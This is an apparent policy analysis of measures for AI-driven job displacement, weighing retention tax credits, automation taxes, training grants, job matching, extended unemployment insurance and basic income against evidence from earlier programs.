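Suppose a worker costs a company $80,000 a year. AI takes over their work, and in a new role they would produce work worth $65,000 a year. Keeping them would lose the company $15,000 a year, so it has a reason to lay them off. A tax credit of $15,000 a year would cover the loss, and a larger one would make keeping them the better choice. A smaller credit may be enough, because a layoff can also mean paying for severance and later hiring.

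The credit has to last until the worker has learned the new role. If their output rises by $5,000 a year, credits of $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000 over three years are enough, and after that their output covers their cost. If their output stays at $65,000, the company has the same reason to lay them off when the credit ends.

The larger problem is that the government cannot know which workers the company would have laid off. Suppose 100 workers qualify for the $15,000 credit, but the company would have laid off only ten of them. The government pays $1.5 million to save ten jobs, or $150,000 a year for each, nearly twice what the worker costs. If the company would have laid off 50, each job saved costs $30,000. In the first case, most of the money goes to the company's owners for keeping workers they would have kept anyway, which conflicts with the policy's aim of reducing inequality.

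The cost to the economy is much smaller than the cost to the government, and it depends on what the worker would have done otherwise. If they would have found another job producing $80,000 right away, keeping them costs $15,000 in lost output. If they would have been unemployed all year, keeping them adds $65,000. The break-even point is about ten weeks of unemployment. In the US wage insurance study, workers just too young for the scheme were out of work for 18 months on average, so even a mediocre new role could be better than a layoff.

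Anthropic does not define a "substantially different" role. Under a loose definition, a company could claim the credit just by giving a support agent a new title. A strict definition, such as one requiring a change of official occupation, would be easier to audit but would exclude an accountant who stops keeping books and starts advising clients.

The credit also does nothing for people who have not yet been hired, and a company that fills new roles with existing staff has fewer openings for graduates.

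### What earlier subsidies achieved

In the framework, Anthropic supports its case with research on short-time work, a policy common in Europe. When a firm cuts employees' hours, the government pays part of their wages so that the firm does not dismiss them. In a 2023 study of Italy's scheme during the Great Recession, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that firms with access to the subsidy cut hours sharply but kept considerably more people on the payroll. The subsidy can be worthwhile in a temporary slump, because firms short of cash may otherwise dismiss people they will soon need again.

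But firms with low productivity were more likely to use the scheme. When the slump lasted, the subsidy kept workers in these firms and made it harder for more productive firms to grow. Anthropic accepts this objection and says that retention incentives can prop up weak firms.

AI is more likely to resemble the lasting slump, since a task that AI has taken over will probably not return to people. Anthropic's condition that workers change roles partly addresses this, because the credit would not pay anyone to wait for old work to come back. But it would still keep workers at the same employer, though they might be more useful elsewhere.

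The US tried something closer to a retention credit during the pandemic. In March 2020, Congress created the Employee Retention Credit for businesses that had to close or lost much of their revenue. In 2021 it was worth up to $7,000 per employee per quarter. Smaller employers could claim it for all their staff, including workers they had no plans to dismiss. They could also claim it years later by amending old tax returns, when the money could no longer affect whether they kept workers. The credit cost more than $200 billion, far above early official estimates.

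Promoters encouraged businesses to apply whether or not they qualified, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stopped processing new claims in September 2023. In June 2024, after reviewing more than a million outstanding claims, the IRS reported that between 10 and 20% showed clear signs of error and another 60 to 70% carried an unacceptable risk of error. These figures do not give the error rate of the whole program, because outstanding claims may have been more likely to contain errors than those already paid.

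Anthropic lists fraud and noncompliance as problems the design would have to solve, but proposes no solution. Experience with the pandemic credit suggests barring claims for past periods and paying only for the number of staff above a benchmark, such as the employment trend at similar firms. An AI-related change of role would be harder to verify than a fall in revenue, which tax records show.

### Doing more with the same staff

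Companies could avoid some layoffs without a subsidy by using AI to produce more with the same staff. Anthropic distinguishes this from using AI to produce the same amount with fewer people. If AI doubles the productivity of a ten-person team, the company can keep five people, or keep all ten and sell twice as much. Anthropic would like companies to build training into their use of AI, redesign junior jobs around it, and decide in advance how to use the time it saves. Anthropic offers business customers training and tools to measure how well their staff use AI.

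Neither the framework nor Amodei's essay gives figures on how many customers follow this advice or whether they employ more people as a result. The Stanford payroll study found that employment of young people was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers, but it does not show that advice from AI companies contributed to this.

Some prominent companies have also made the opposite choice. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mentions the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. The paper also reports that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer support agents with AI. Executives may have other reasons to credit AI for layoffs, as Jensen Huang complains, but such cases show that companies are willing to cut jobs to save money.

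Tools that help people work may not raise their pay. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, discuss ride-hailing apps, which reduce the time drivers spend looking for passengers. Each driver can offer more rides, but Korinek and Stiglitz think demand grew by less than supply, so drivers' pay fell. A company that wants to do more with its staff likewise needs customers who will buy more.

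### Why a firm may not slow down alone

Anthropic wants pace rules to cover every firm so that none loses its market by slowing down alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a second reason, which is that displaced workers are also customers, and a firm that lays them off bears only a small part of the resulting drop in spending.

If a worker earns $80,000, then under the paper's illustrative assumptions AI can do the job for 30% of that, or $24,000, and the firm saves $56,000 by automating. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $56,000 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $28,000 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated loses $2,800 of those sales, and its nine rivals lose $25,200 between them.

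In the model, each further job is harder to automate. If the ten firms could act as one, they would stop when automating the next job cost $28,000, the $56,000 saving minus $28,000 in lost sales. Acting alone, each firm continues until the cost reaches $53,200, so it automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for all of them. With very many competitors, each automates twice as much as would be best. The extra automation harms owners as well as workers.

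A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm profits most by automating more, whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can fully correct the problem. In the example, the tax would be $25,200 per automated job, equal to the sales rivals lose.

The size of this effect depends on how much of their income workers spend within their own industry, and half is implausibly high for most industries. A law firm's clerks buy few legal services. If the share were 1%, the industry would lose only $560 in sales per job, and firms would automate 1% too much from the industry's point of view. The rest of the lost spending would hurt firms in other industries. This supports rules for the whole economy over agreements within an industry, although the model includes only one industry and does not calculate effects on others.

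Anthropic has not said what its pace rules would require. They could include longer notice periods, limits on layoffs per quarter or a fee for each layoff. All three would mainly affect firms that already have many employees, because a startup that relies on AI from the beginning has nobody to lay off. A tax on automation would cover startups too, but foreign competitors could escape both the tax and the pace rules. Limits on layoffs might also make firms more reluctant to hire.

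Compliance is another weakness. US law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. In a 2003 report that Anthropic cites, the Government Accountability Office found that employers gave notice in only about a third of the cases that the law appeared to cover.

### The economic case for slower automation

The other economic arguments for slowing automation do not depend on lost sales. Anthropic cites Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2024) and Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) as evidence that retention incentives can reduce harm to workers. It cites Korinek and Stiglitz for the pace rules. The table compares the three.

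| Study | What goes wrong | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers have no insurance against automation and change occupations slowly | A tax on automation technology of 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, then phased out |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers change occupations slowly and cannot borrow enough in the meantime | A tax of about 5%, rising to 7% over a decade and falling to nearly zero by year 25 |
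| Korinek and Stiglitz | The government cannot transfer enough money from winners to losers | A tax or subsidy that depends on whom a technology helps; no rate calculated |

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, people who compete with a machine can earn no more than the machine costs, so a 10% tax on the machine raises their wage by 10%. The tax helps because few of them move quickly to other work. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year, so half would still be there after 26 years. Affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. Their overall loss was equivalent to 1–3% of consumption, but with the tax they would have lost nothing or gained up to 1%.

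Lehr and Restrepo find support for a temporary tax on using AI to replace workers, but estimate no benefit from slowing technological progress itself, so their results don't support delaying better models. A modest tax stops firms from automating tasks where the machine barely saves money, so the economy loses little output, whereas slower progress makes every machine less productive, including those that save a great deal. Lehr and Restrepo also note that a tax would be unnecessary if the government could identify displaced workers and compensate them directly.

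Beraja and Zorzi identify an inefficiency that would justify taxing automation even if the government did not care about inequality. Displaced workers who expect to earn more in a few years often can't borrow against that income, so money now is worth much more to them than money later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so they impose the largest losses when workers can least afford them. In the model, the best tax lengthens the half-life of automation, roughly the time until half of it has happened, from 16 years to 22.

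The estimated gain in social welfare is small, at 0.20%. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), had put the welfare gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the result is sensitive to how economists build the model. But wage supplements are an expensive alternative, because they would have to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000 to help them as much as the tax does.

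In Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model, the market is efficient and the only problem is distribution. Suppose capital makes up 40% of the economy's resources. Firms then automate 40% of tasks, and owners of capital receive 40% of income. A government that gave owners a weight of only 20% in its decisions, and could not transfer money to workers, would choose a level of automation between 20% and 40%. It would accept lower output in return for a larger share of income for workers.

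Korinek and Stiglitz also describe two ways the market does fail. Firms may choose less productive technology because it makes employees easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining position. Firms also give too little weight to the meaning and social contact that people get from work, since these have no market price. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests lower taxes on labor and possibly a targeted tax on technology that only replaces workers. He also wants the government to consider the likely effect on jobs when it funds AI research.

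These studies support a retention credit only indirectly. All three analyze taxes that reduce automation, whereas Anthropic's credit rewards firms that adopt AI and keep their staff. The credit could speed up automation by making AI cheaper to adopt. The numerical estimates also come from the automation of routine jobs since the 1980s, which took decades, and Amodei expects AI to move much faster.

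Speed could matter more than these estimates suggest if retraining has limited capacity. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models an economy where displaced workers must go through a retraining system of fixed size. If the system can take 100,000 people a year, it can handle a million displaced workers over ten years. If the same million lose their jobs within two years, 800,000 are still waiting for retraining at the end of that period, and some permanently stop looking for work.

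Anthropic's pace rules would take effect later than this research supports. The taxes in both numerical studies are highest within the first decade or so, while workers are still moving to new occupations. Anthropic would wait until unemployment reached about 10%, when many of the layoffs would already have happened. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, which could happen well before unemployment reaches 10%.

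### Can AI's gains cover the cost?

Amodei replies that AI's productivity gains can make up for the inefficiency of pro-employment policies. This is plausible for the retention credit if the gains are large. Suppose a million workers stay in roles where each produces $15,000 less than they cost. The economy loses at most about $15 billion a year, even if they would otherwise have found jobs where they produced as much as they cost. In the "substantial" scenario of Anthropic's economic model, AI adds $2.8 trillion to annual GDP, almost 200 times as much.

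The subsidy could cost the government ten times as much, $150 billion a year, if only one in ten subsidized workers would have lost their job without it. That is about 5% of the gain in the substantial scenario but 28% of the $540 billion gain in the modest one. The government would also have to raise the money, and in the model most of the gain goes to owners of capital.

Amodei's reply is weakest for so-so automation, which eliminates jobs but brings little new income. It also omits losses that build up over time. A tax credit that keeps weak firms in business for a year costs little, but if it discourages workers from moving to growing firms for a decade, it could reduce the gains meant to pay for it.

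### Why the same tools could do harm in Tier 3

Anthropic thinks that measures tying income more closely to employment could do harm in a lasting restructuring. Retention credits are an obvious example, and Anthropic does not include them among its Tier 3 measures.

Suppose AI improves until it can do the new role for $10,000 a year. The company will pay no more than that for the worker's output, so it needs a credit of $70,000 to keep someone who costs $80,000. The government could instead give the $70,000 directly to the worker, or divide it between two people, one of whom might never have had a job. The economy would lose only $10,000 of output. Under the credit, support depends on having been an employee at the right time, and the employer decides who keeps it. Companies and workers who rely on the credit would have a strong reason to oppose ending it.

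Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion in the later version of *Steering Technological Progress* (2026). As AI lowers the value of labor, the benefit of steering technology toward workers rises at first, but beyond a critical point it falls and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering is also more beneficial where the government is bad at delivering support through a safety net.

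It will be hard to know when the economy has passed that point. If the government withdraws the credits too early, workers who could have learned a new role will lose their jobs. If it keeps the credits too long, it will pay for work that nobody needs, though a fixed end date for each worker's credit would limit this. Some subsidized work could still be worth keeping for its own sake. Anthropic wants more public spending on care, teaching and similar jobs in Tier 3, partly because it thinks work gives people something that income alone does not.

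## Training grants and job matching

A retention credit can at best keep people with their current employer. Many displaced workers will have to change employers, and often occupations, and several of the proposals are meant to make that easier. In the essay, Amodei lists training grants and infrastructure for matching employers with workers but describes neither. In the framework, Anthropic puts both in Tier 1 and adds easier entry to licensed occupations.

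Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he was "a little skeptical of retraining programs" but would include them among the responses. Anthropic calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed. It would fund short courses tied to particular employers, for jobs in strong demand now.

### Paying employers to take on trainees

Anthropic's October 2025 list of policy ideas included a training grant proposed by American Compass, a conservative think tank. Its chief economist, Oren Cass, sets out the design in *A proposal for funding employer-led noncollege pathways instead of higher education failure*. The government would pay an employer $10,000 a year for each trainee, who could be anyone working at least 15 hours a week and spending at least another 15 in certified training. A firm, a union or a community college could provide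 the training. The grant would cover wages of about $13 an hour for the hours worked, and the employer would pay for the rest.

Cass argues that firms train too little because a worker with new skills can leave for a competitor. The public wants workers to have skills that other employers will pay for, so he thinks the public should share the cost of training. He would take the money from higher education, on which federal and state governments spend more than $200 billion a year. Shifting half of that spending to training over ten years would eventually pay for 10 million trainees a year.

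The obvious risk is that employers take the grant and teach little. In *Fund on-the-job training, not just college*, a shorter brief, American Compass answers that trainees can leave a bad program and that the Labor Department could stop funding programs that miss their own targets. The training would also have to relate to the job, so a convenience store could not claim the grant for a cashier who is studying nursing. But an employer could still claim the grant for people it would have hired and trained anyway, which is also the main weakness of the retention credit.

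The grant has an advantage over the retention credit because it rewards employers for hiring newcomers, including the young people whose hiring has slowed.

Existing federal programs of this kind are small. The Department of Labor awarded just over $86 million to 14 states in September 2025 to reimburse employers for part of their training costs, according to its *Industry-Driven Skills Training Fund Grant Summaries* (2026). At $10,000 per trainee, that would pay for about 8,600 people.

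### Deducting training like equipment

Another idea on the October list would change the tax code. Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, notes that a US firm can deduct the full cost of a robot or an AI server in the year it buys it. The firm can deduct training only if it maintains or improves skills for the employee's current work and does not prepare them for a new occupation. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the firm saves $2,100 in tax on a $10,000 machine but nothing on a $10,000 course that fails this test.

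Sharfuddin would make all job-related training immediately deductible. She would also abolish the $5,250 annual limit on tax-free educational help for each employee, which Congress set in 1986 and has since lost nearly two-thirds of its value. The present rules discourage moves from an automated job into a substantially different one, which Anthropic wants its retention credit to reward.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel disputes the broader claim that the tax code favors machines over people. He notes that since a 2025 tax law, firms can deduct equipment as quickly as wages. He and Sharfuddin can both be right, because her complaint is about training rather than wages. The Tax Foundation agrees with her that the code discourages training for new jobs.

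It is less clear that a deduction would lead to much more training. Sharfuddin cites a 2004 study by Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek, which examined an extra tax deduction that Dutch firms could claim for training workers aged 40 or over. Training was 15 to 20% more common among workers just above the age limit than among those just below it, but largely because firms changed whom they trained and when.

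### What trials of government training found

The National JTPA Study tested training and job search help under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal program for poor job seekers in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites to the program or a control group. Howard Bloom and colleagues reported in 1997 that participation raised women's earnings by about 15% and men's by about 8% over 30 months. Young people who had left school gained little or nothing.

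The Labor Department later ran a similar trial of the Workforce Investment Act, the successor program, in 28 local areas. One group could use only basic services such as workshops, a second also received personal help such as career counseling, and a third could get funding for training as well. According to American Compass's summary of the results, people in the third group earned less while they were training and about the same as the second group afterwards. Fewer than half of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

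This was a weak test of training, because people offered funding were not much more likely to train than people who were not. Anthropic cites the same trial for the more favorable finding that counseling and job search help modestly raised earnings.

The results also depend on when researchers measure them. In a 2018 study, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations from many countries. On average, training raised employment by about two percentage points in the first year after a program and by six to seven points later. Help with job search had smaller effects of one to two points. Programs did better in recessions, which is encouraging for Tier 2, but the jobs lost in an ordinary recession mostly come back.

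### Why sectoral programs do better

Sectoral programs train people for particular jobs in one industry, such as healthcare or information technology. In a 2020 paper, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized trials of such programs and found that the programs raised earnings by 11 to 40%. Participants gained mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations, and partly because more of them had work.

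Three features seem to explain these results:

- **Screening.** Providers select applicants who have the basic skills and motivation to finish. In WorkAdvance, one of the programs, roughly one applicant in five enrolled.
- **Employer ties.** Employers help design the course, so graduates leave with skills and certificates that local firms recognize.
- **Demand.** Providers choose occupations with many vacancies and a path to promotion.

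Researchers chose the control group from applicants who had also passed the screening, so screening does not invalidate the results. But the trials cannot show whether the training would help applicants the providers turned away. If a million displaced workers applied and one in five passed, the other 800,000 would need another form of help.

The other two features also limit scale. Staff build relationships with employers one at a time, and a city with 500 IT support vacancies can absorb 100 graduates but not 5,000. The programs are expensive. Year Up, which trains young adults and places them in internships, cost about $28,000 per participant, though employers paid more than half of that. At that price, training a million people would cost $28 billion.

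AI may also threaten the jobs that some of the best programs trained people for. Per Scholas in New York, the WorkAdvance provider with the strongest results, taught IT support, and Year Up prepared people for entry-level work in technology and finance. Amodei expects AI to take over much of this kind of work.

Anthropic acknowledges in its July 2026 research agenda that the evidence on retraining "may not generalize" to disruption by AI. It suggests a statewide "fire drill," which would at least show whether good programs can grow quickly.

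### Better matching and easier licensing

Anthropic also wants to invest in AI-powered job platforms that match people by skill instead of job title. Workers would have a Learning and Employment Record, a digital record of their courses, certificates and past jobs. They could keep it in an app called a skills wallet and share it with employers. An insurance claims clerk might then see an opening in hospital billing that requires most of the same skills.

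The framework cites three experiments with job recommendations:

| Study | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belot and colleagues, 2019, Scotland | About 300 job seekers searched online for 12 weeks, and half saw suggestions for related occupations | Roughly 40% more job interviews; too small to measure the effect on jobs found |
| Behaghel and colleagues, 2025, France | 1.2 million job seekers, some of whom received suggestions of firms likely to hire | Women found jobs at a 2% higher rate |
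| Le Barbanchon and colleagues, 2023, Sweden | An algorithm recommended vacancies on the country's largest job board | Employment 0.6% higher within six months |

The effects on employment in the two large experiments are small. If 500,000 out of a million job seekers would have found work anyway, a 0.6% increase means 3,000 more people with jobs. That may still be worthwhile, because recommendations cost very little once the software exists. Better AI might improve the recommendations, but matching helps only when there are suitable vacancies that people overlook.

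Licensing reform is meant to help displaced workers who find a vacancy but need a state license to fill it. About 24% of US workers hold a license or certification. Anthropic proposes federal money for states that recognize licenses from other states or shorten the path to qualification, without weakening the rules on what licensed workers may do. It cites a 2023 study by Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, who compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15% but reduces employment in the occupation by 29%, and leaves workers and consumers, taken together, worse off. The study provides little evidence about doctors and other professions that every state licenses. Reform could also lower the pay of current license holders, which would give them a reason to oppose it.

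### The warning from Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the program that included the former US wage insurance scheme, was an earlier attempt to retrain workers displaced by one particular cause. It began in 1962 and offered free training, income support and help with moving to people who lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes how the program repeatedly failed to reach these workers. The government approved none of the 26 applications it received in the program's first six years. The approval rate rose to 81% in 1980 and fell below 15% a year later, when the Reagan administration took a stricter approach.

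TAA was also far too small when the need was greatest. Economists estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Workers often waited months or years for help because officials first had to establish that trade had caused the layoff.

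Studies disagree about how much the program helped the people it reached. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants had roughly caught up with other unemployed workers after four years, but had not made up the earnings they lost while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. In 2018, Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient or strict investigators, and found that those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's method accounts better for differences between participants and other workers, and he followed people for longer.

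Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) stopped accepting new workers in 2022. It had 6,886 participants in fiscal 2023, according to *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would revive the program.

Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined a similar program for AI, Automation Adjustment Assistance, which appeared on Anthropic's October list. It would start at about $700 million a year, close to the former budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and grow or shrink with displacement. A tax on the AI revenue of very large companies could pay for any expansion. At $10,000 per person, $700 million would cover 70,000 people, so the program would need to grow quickly in a serious disruption.

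Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would combine retraining with longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the Tier 2 aid for hard-hit industries, which could include income support, subsidized retraining and help with moving.

Like Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program limited to AI layoffs would have trouble determining who qualifies. Equitable Growth suggests automatically qualifying anyone who loses a job in certain high-risk occupations. But it would prefer to offer most help to all displaced workers, because it sees no good reason to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. Broader eligibility would also avoid the delays that made TAA ineffective for many people.

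### Will there be jobs to train for?

Training can fill existing vacancies, but it does much less to create new ones. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 80 vacancies, 30 of them for nurses, and none of the job seekers is a nurse. At most 50 people can find work. If 30 job seekers train as nurses, all 80 vacancies can be filled, but 20 people remain unemployed, and further training mostly changes who gets the jobs.

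Workers move out of cognitive work slowly in Anthropic's economic model. Good training could ease that move, but if AI and robots could also do the jobs assumed to be safe in the model, there would be little left to train for.

The skill also has to stay valuable long enough to repay the cost of learning it. In Hyman's study, retrained workers gained an average of $5,000 a year, so they needed about two years to recover the $10,000 they had given up, not counting what the government spent. If AI could do the new job within a year of the end of the course, they would have lost money by enrolling. Short courses reduce this risk, and so does training for work that AI is slow to take over, such as nursing or electrical work. But forecasts of which jobs are safe may be wrong, and a long course requires forecasting further ahead.

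Anthropic concedes that retraining and job matching "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium" if AI becomes a general substitute for labor. For Tier 3, it proposes public spending on care and teaching, which would create jobs that people could train for, though taxpayers would have to fund both the jobs and the training.

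## Income support, from unemployment insurance to basic income

Training cannot create job openings, so people who cannot find work need another source of income. In the essay, Amodei mentions universal basic income (UBI) only as a possible mechanism if demand for labor falls permanently, and he does not discuss unemployment insurance (UI). In its framework, Anthropic starts income support earlier, with longer UI benefits in Tier 2, and lists UBI only as a candidate for Tier 3.

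### Longer unemployment insurance

Regular UI replaces roughly half of a worker's former pay, up to a maximum that each state sets. Most states pay it for 26 weeks, but some pay for as few as 12. Anthropic considers UI the most direct and best-tested way to support displaced workers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that UI already exists in all 50 states, while UBI would need a gigantic budget and new infrastructure.

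Since 1970, a program called Extended Benefits has added weeks of UI in states with high unemployment. Each state's own figures determine when the extra weeks start:

| Measure | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate (all states) | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the past two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured unemployment rate (optional) | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
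| Total unemployment rate (optional) | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either of the past two years | Up to 13 |
| Total unemployment rate (optional) | 8% | Same as above | Up to 20 |

The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing regular UI divided by the number of jobs that UI covers. It leaves out new graduates, people who never claim, and people whose benefits have run out. If 10% of the labor force is unemployed and 40% of the unemployed draw regular benefits, the insured rate is only about 4%, so a state that relies on it pays no extension. The rate can even fall as long-term unemployment rises, because more people use up their benefits. The total unemployment rate is a better guide, but many states adopted it during the Great Recession only for as long as the federal government paid the whole cost of the extra weeks, rather than the half it normally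 pays.

The total unemployment rate also responds slowly to job losses, because the rule uses a three-month average. If unemployment in a state starts at 4% and rises by half a point a month, it reaches 6.5% in the fifth month. The three-month average reaches 6.5% in the sixth month, and the government publishes that figure in the seventh. In a state with 12 weeks of regular UI, people who lost their jobs early on will have been without benefits for months by then.

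The comparison with earlier years is a bigger problem if AI displaces workers permanently. Suppose unemployment doubles from 5% to 10% and stays there. The extra weeks are available for about two years, because 10% is still well above the rate two years earlier. After that, the rate in both comparison years is also 10%, so the extension ends even though unemployment has not fallen. This problem arose after the Great Recession, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two.

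Congress has also had to pass emergency extensions in each severe downturn. After 2008 they brought the maximum to 99 weeks, but Congress let the program lapse for about seven weeks in the summer of 2010. Anthropic therefore wants extensions to be automatic and uniform across states. The only threshold it gives is the 10% unemployment that describes Tier 2. If that were the trigger, it would be stricter than the current optional one of 6.5%. Any unemployment trigger could also miss the early damage. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before employment.

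A better trigger helps little if states cannot pay on time. In one week in the spring of 2020, more than 6 million people filed new claims, nearly nine times the previous record. Congress wanted to replace most of their lost pay, but many state computer systems could not calculate a separate supplement for each worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. Some workers waited months for their first payment. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programs had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

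Anthropic wants modern systems that process claims faster, adjust quickly when benefits change, and check identities across states in real time. Many other countries would have to start with less developed systems. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to the International Labour Organization.

### Do longer benefits discourage work?

The usual objection to longer unemployment benefits is that people search less for work while they receive them. This is hard to test because benefits last longest where jobs are scarcest. In a 2019 study that Anthropic cites, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis addressed this problem by using errors in early unemployment estimates. Extensions depend on preliminary figures that statisticians later revise, so two states with the same true unemployment rate could have benefits of different lengths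 just because one state's first estimate was too high.

These accidental differences had little effect on unemployment. The economists concluded that extended benefits raised the US unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points in the Great Recession, when it peaked at 10%. By contrast, Marcus Hagedorn and co-authors compared neighboring counties on either side of state borders in 2013 and attributed most of the lasting rise in unemployment to the extensions. I find the 2019 method more convincing than a border comparison because statistical errors have nothing to do with a state's economy, but most of the errors were short-lived.

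The larger unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic gave economists a second test. Ganong and co-authors (2021) used bank account data from JPMorgan Chase customers and found that these benefits reduced employment by less than 1%. Kyle Coombs and colleagues followed people in the 22 states that ended the pandemic benefits early, in June 2021. The share of them receiving UI fell by 35 percentage points compared with other states, while the share with a job rose by only 4.4 points. On average they lost $278 a week in benefits, earned $14 more, and spent $145 less.

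Ganong and Noel found in 2019 that households cut their spending by about 12% when their unemployment insurance ran out, even though they knew the date in advance. They estimated that extending benefits does four times as much to protect consumption as raising weekly payments.

The findings on spending should hold in a lasting disruption, since rent and food cost the same whatever caused the layoff. The findings on work are less certain to carry over. When few firms are hiring, a person who searches less mostly leaves a vacancy for somebody else, so total employment barely changes. This would still be true if AI made jobs scarce for good. But if AI destroys office jobs while hospitals and builders are short of staff, as in Anthropic's economic model, long benefits could delay workers' moves into the jobs that need filling. In addition, many people who lost their jobs in the pandemic expected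 their old employer to call them back, and workers whom AI replaces can't count on that.

Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender compared German workers just below and above the age limits for longer unemployment benefits, over two decades of good and bad economic years. They found that six more months of benefits lengthened the average time without work by less than a month. This is somewhat reassuring, but these workers were looking for jobs in an economy that still had plenty of them.

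The two kinds of shock may also be hard to tell apart as they happen. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. A government could therefore mistake a permanent loss of jobs for an ordinary slump and let support expire just as it becomes clear that the jobs are not coming back.

### People whom unemployment insurance does not reach

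Anthropic's proposed aid for workers in hard-hit industries would avoid the delay of establishing why each person was laid off, but its eligibility rule would be arbitrary. If a call center closed, its agents would qualify, but a cook who lost their job at the café where the agents ate lunch would not.

The monthly payments for basic needs would reach more people. They would go to displaced workers who have used up their UI, and to people entering the labor market who can document that they have searched for a job for some time. People who have never had a job normally can't claim UI. Anthropic wants the payments to secure food, housing and healthcare, but gives no amount. The government could create a new program or expand existing ones.

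At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work. In the spring of 2010, about 45% of the unemployed had been looking for work for more than six months. The same share of 17 million would be about 7.7 million people, and paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost roughly $93 billion a year. Extending UI would reduce the number who need the payments, while jobless graduates would increase it.

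People who choose work in fields with labor shortages, such as elder care, teaching and public safety, would get higher payments. Anthropic doesn't explain whether they would receive this money on top of a normal wage. If so, the money would act as a wage subsidy, and employers might offer lower wages.

### Toward a common floor

In Tier 3, Anthropic would gradually replace benefits tied to former pay with the same amount for everyone.

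Suppose two workers lose jobs that paid $1,200 and $600 a week. Benefits equal to half their former pay would give them $600 and $300 a week. If both benefits move to a floor of $400 over two years, the first worker's benefit falls by a third and the second's rises by a third, so each ends up with $20,800 a year. The first worker might have to sell a house, which is one reason to make the change slowly.

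Anthropic would also extend basic-needs payments to underemployed people and to those who never qualified for UI. The system would then be close to a guaranteed minimum income, and Anthropic describes this floor as a "natural on-ramp" to larger changes such as UBI. The main remaining difference from UBI, which everyone keeps regardless of earnings, is that people lose a guaranteed minimum as they earn more.

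Anthropic warns that the US may enter a period of lasting job displacement with high deficits and recent inflation, which would make income support harder to fund. If displacement coincided with a fiscal crisis, Anthropic would prioritize measures that need no new spending, such as regulatory changes or a requirement to hold private insurance.

### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income (UBI) of $12,000 a year for 270 million adults would cost $3.24 trillion, which is close to 10% of a $33.5 trillion economy and more than 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025. Ending food stamps, the earned income tax credit, unemployment insurance and cash aid for poor elderly and disabled people would save less than a tenth of that cost. Only Social Security is large enough to cover much of it, but the average retiree receives about twice as much from Social Security as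 this UBI would pay.

Despite its cost, the payment is small for anyone who depends on it, since it is below the federal poverty line for a person living alone and about a fifth of what the median full-time worker earns. The government could instead give $36,000 to each of 20 million unemployed people for $720 billion, less than a quarter of the cost. But a person who would lose the $36,000 by taking a job has little reason to accept one that pays $40,000.

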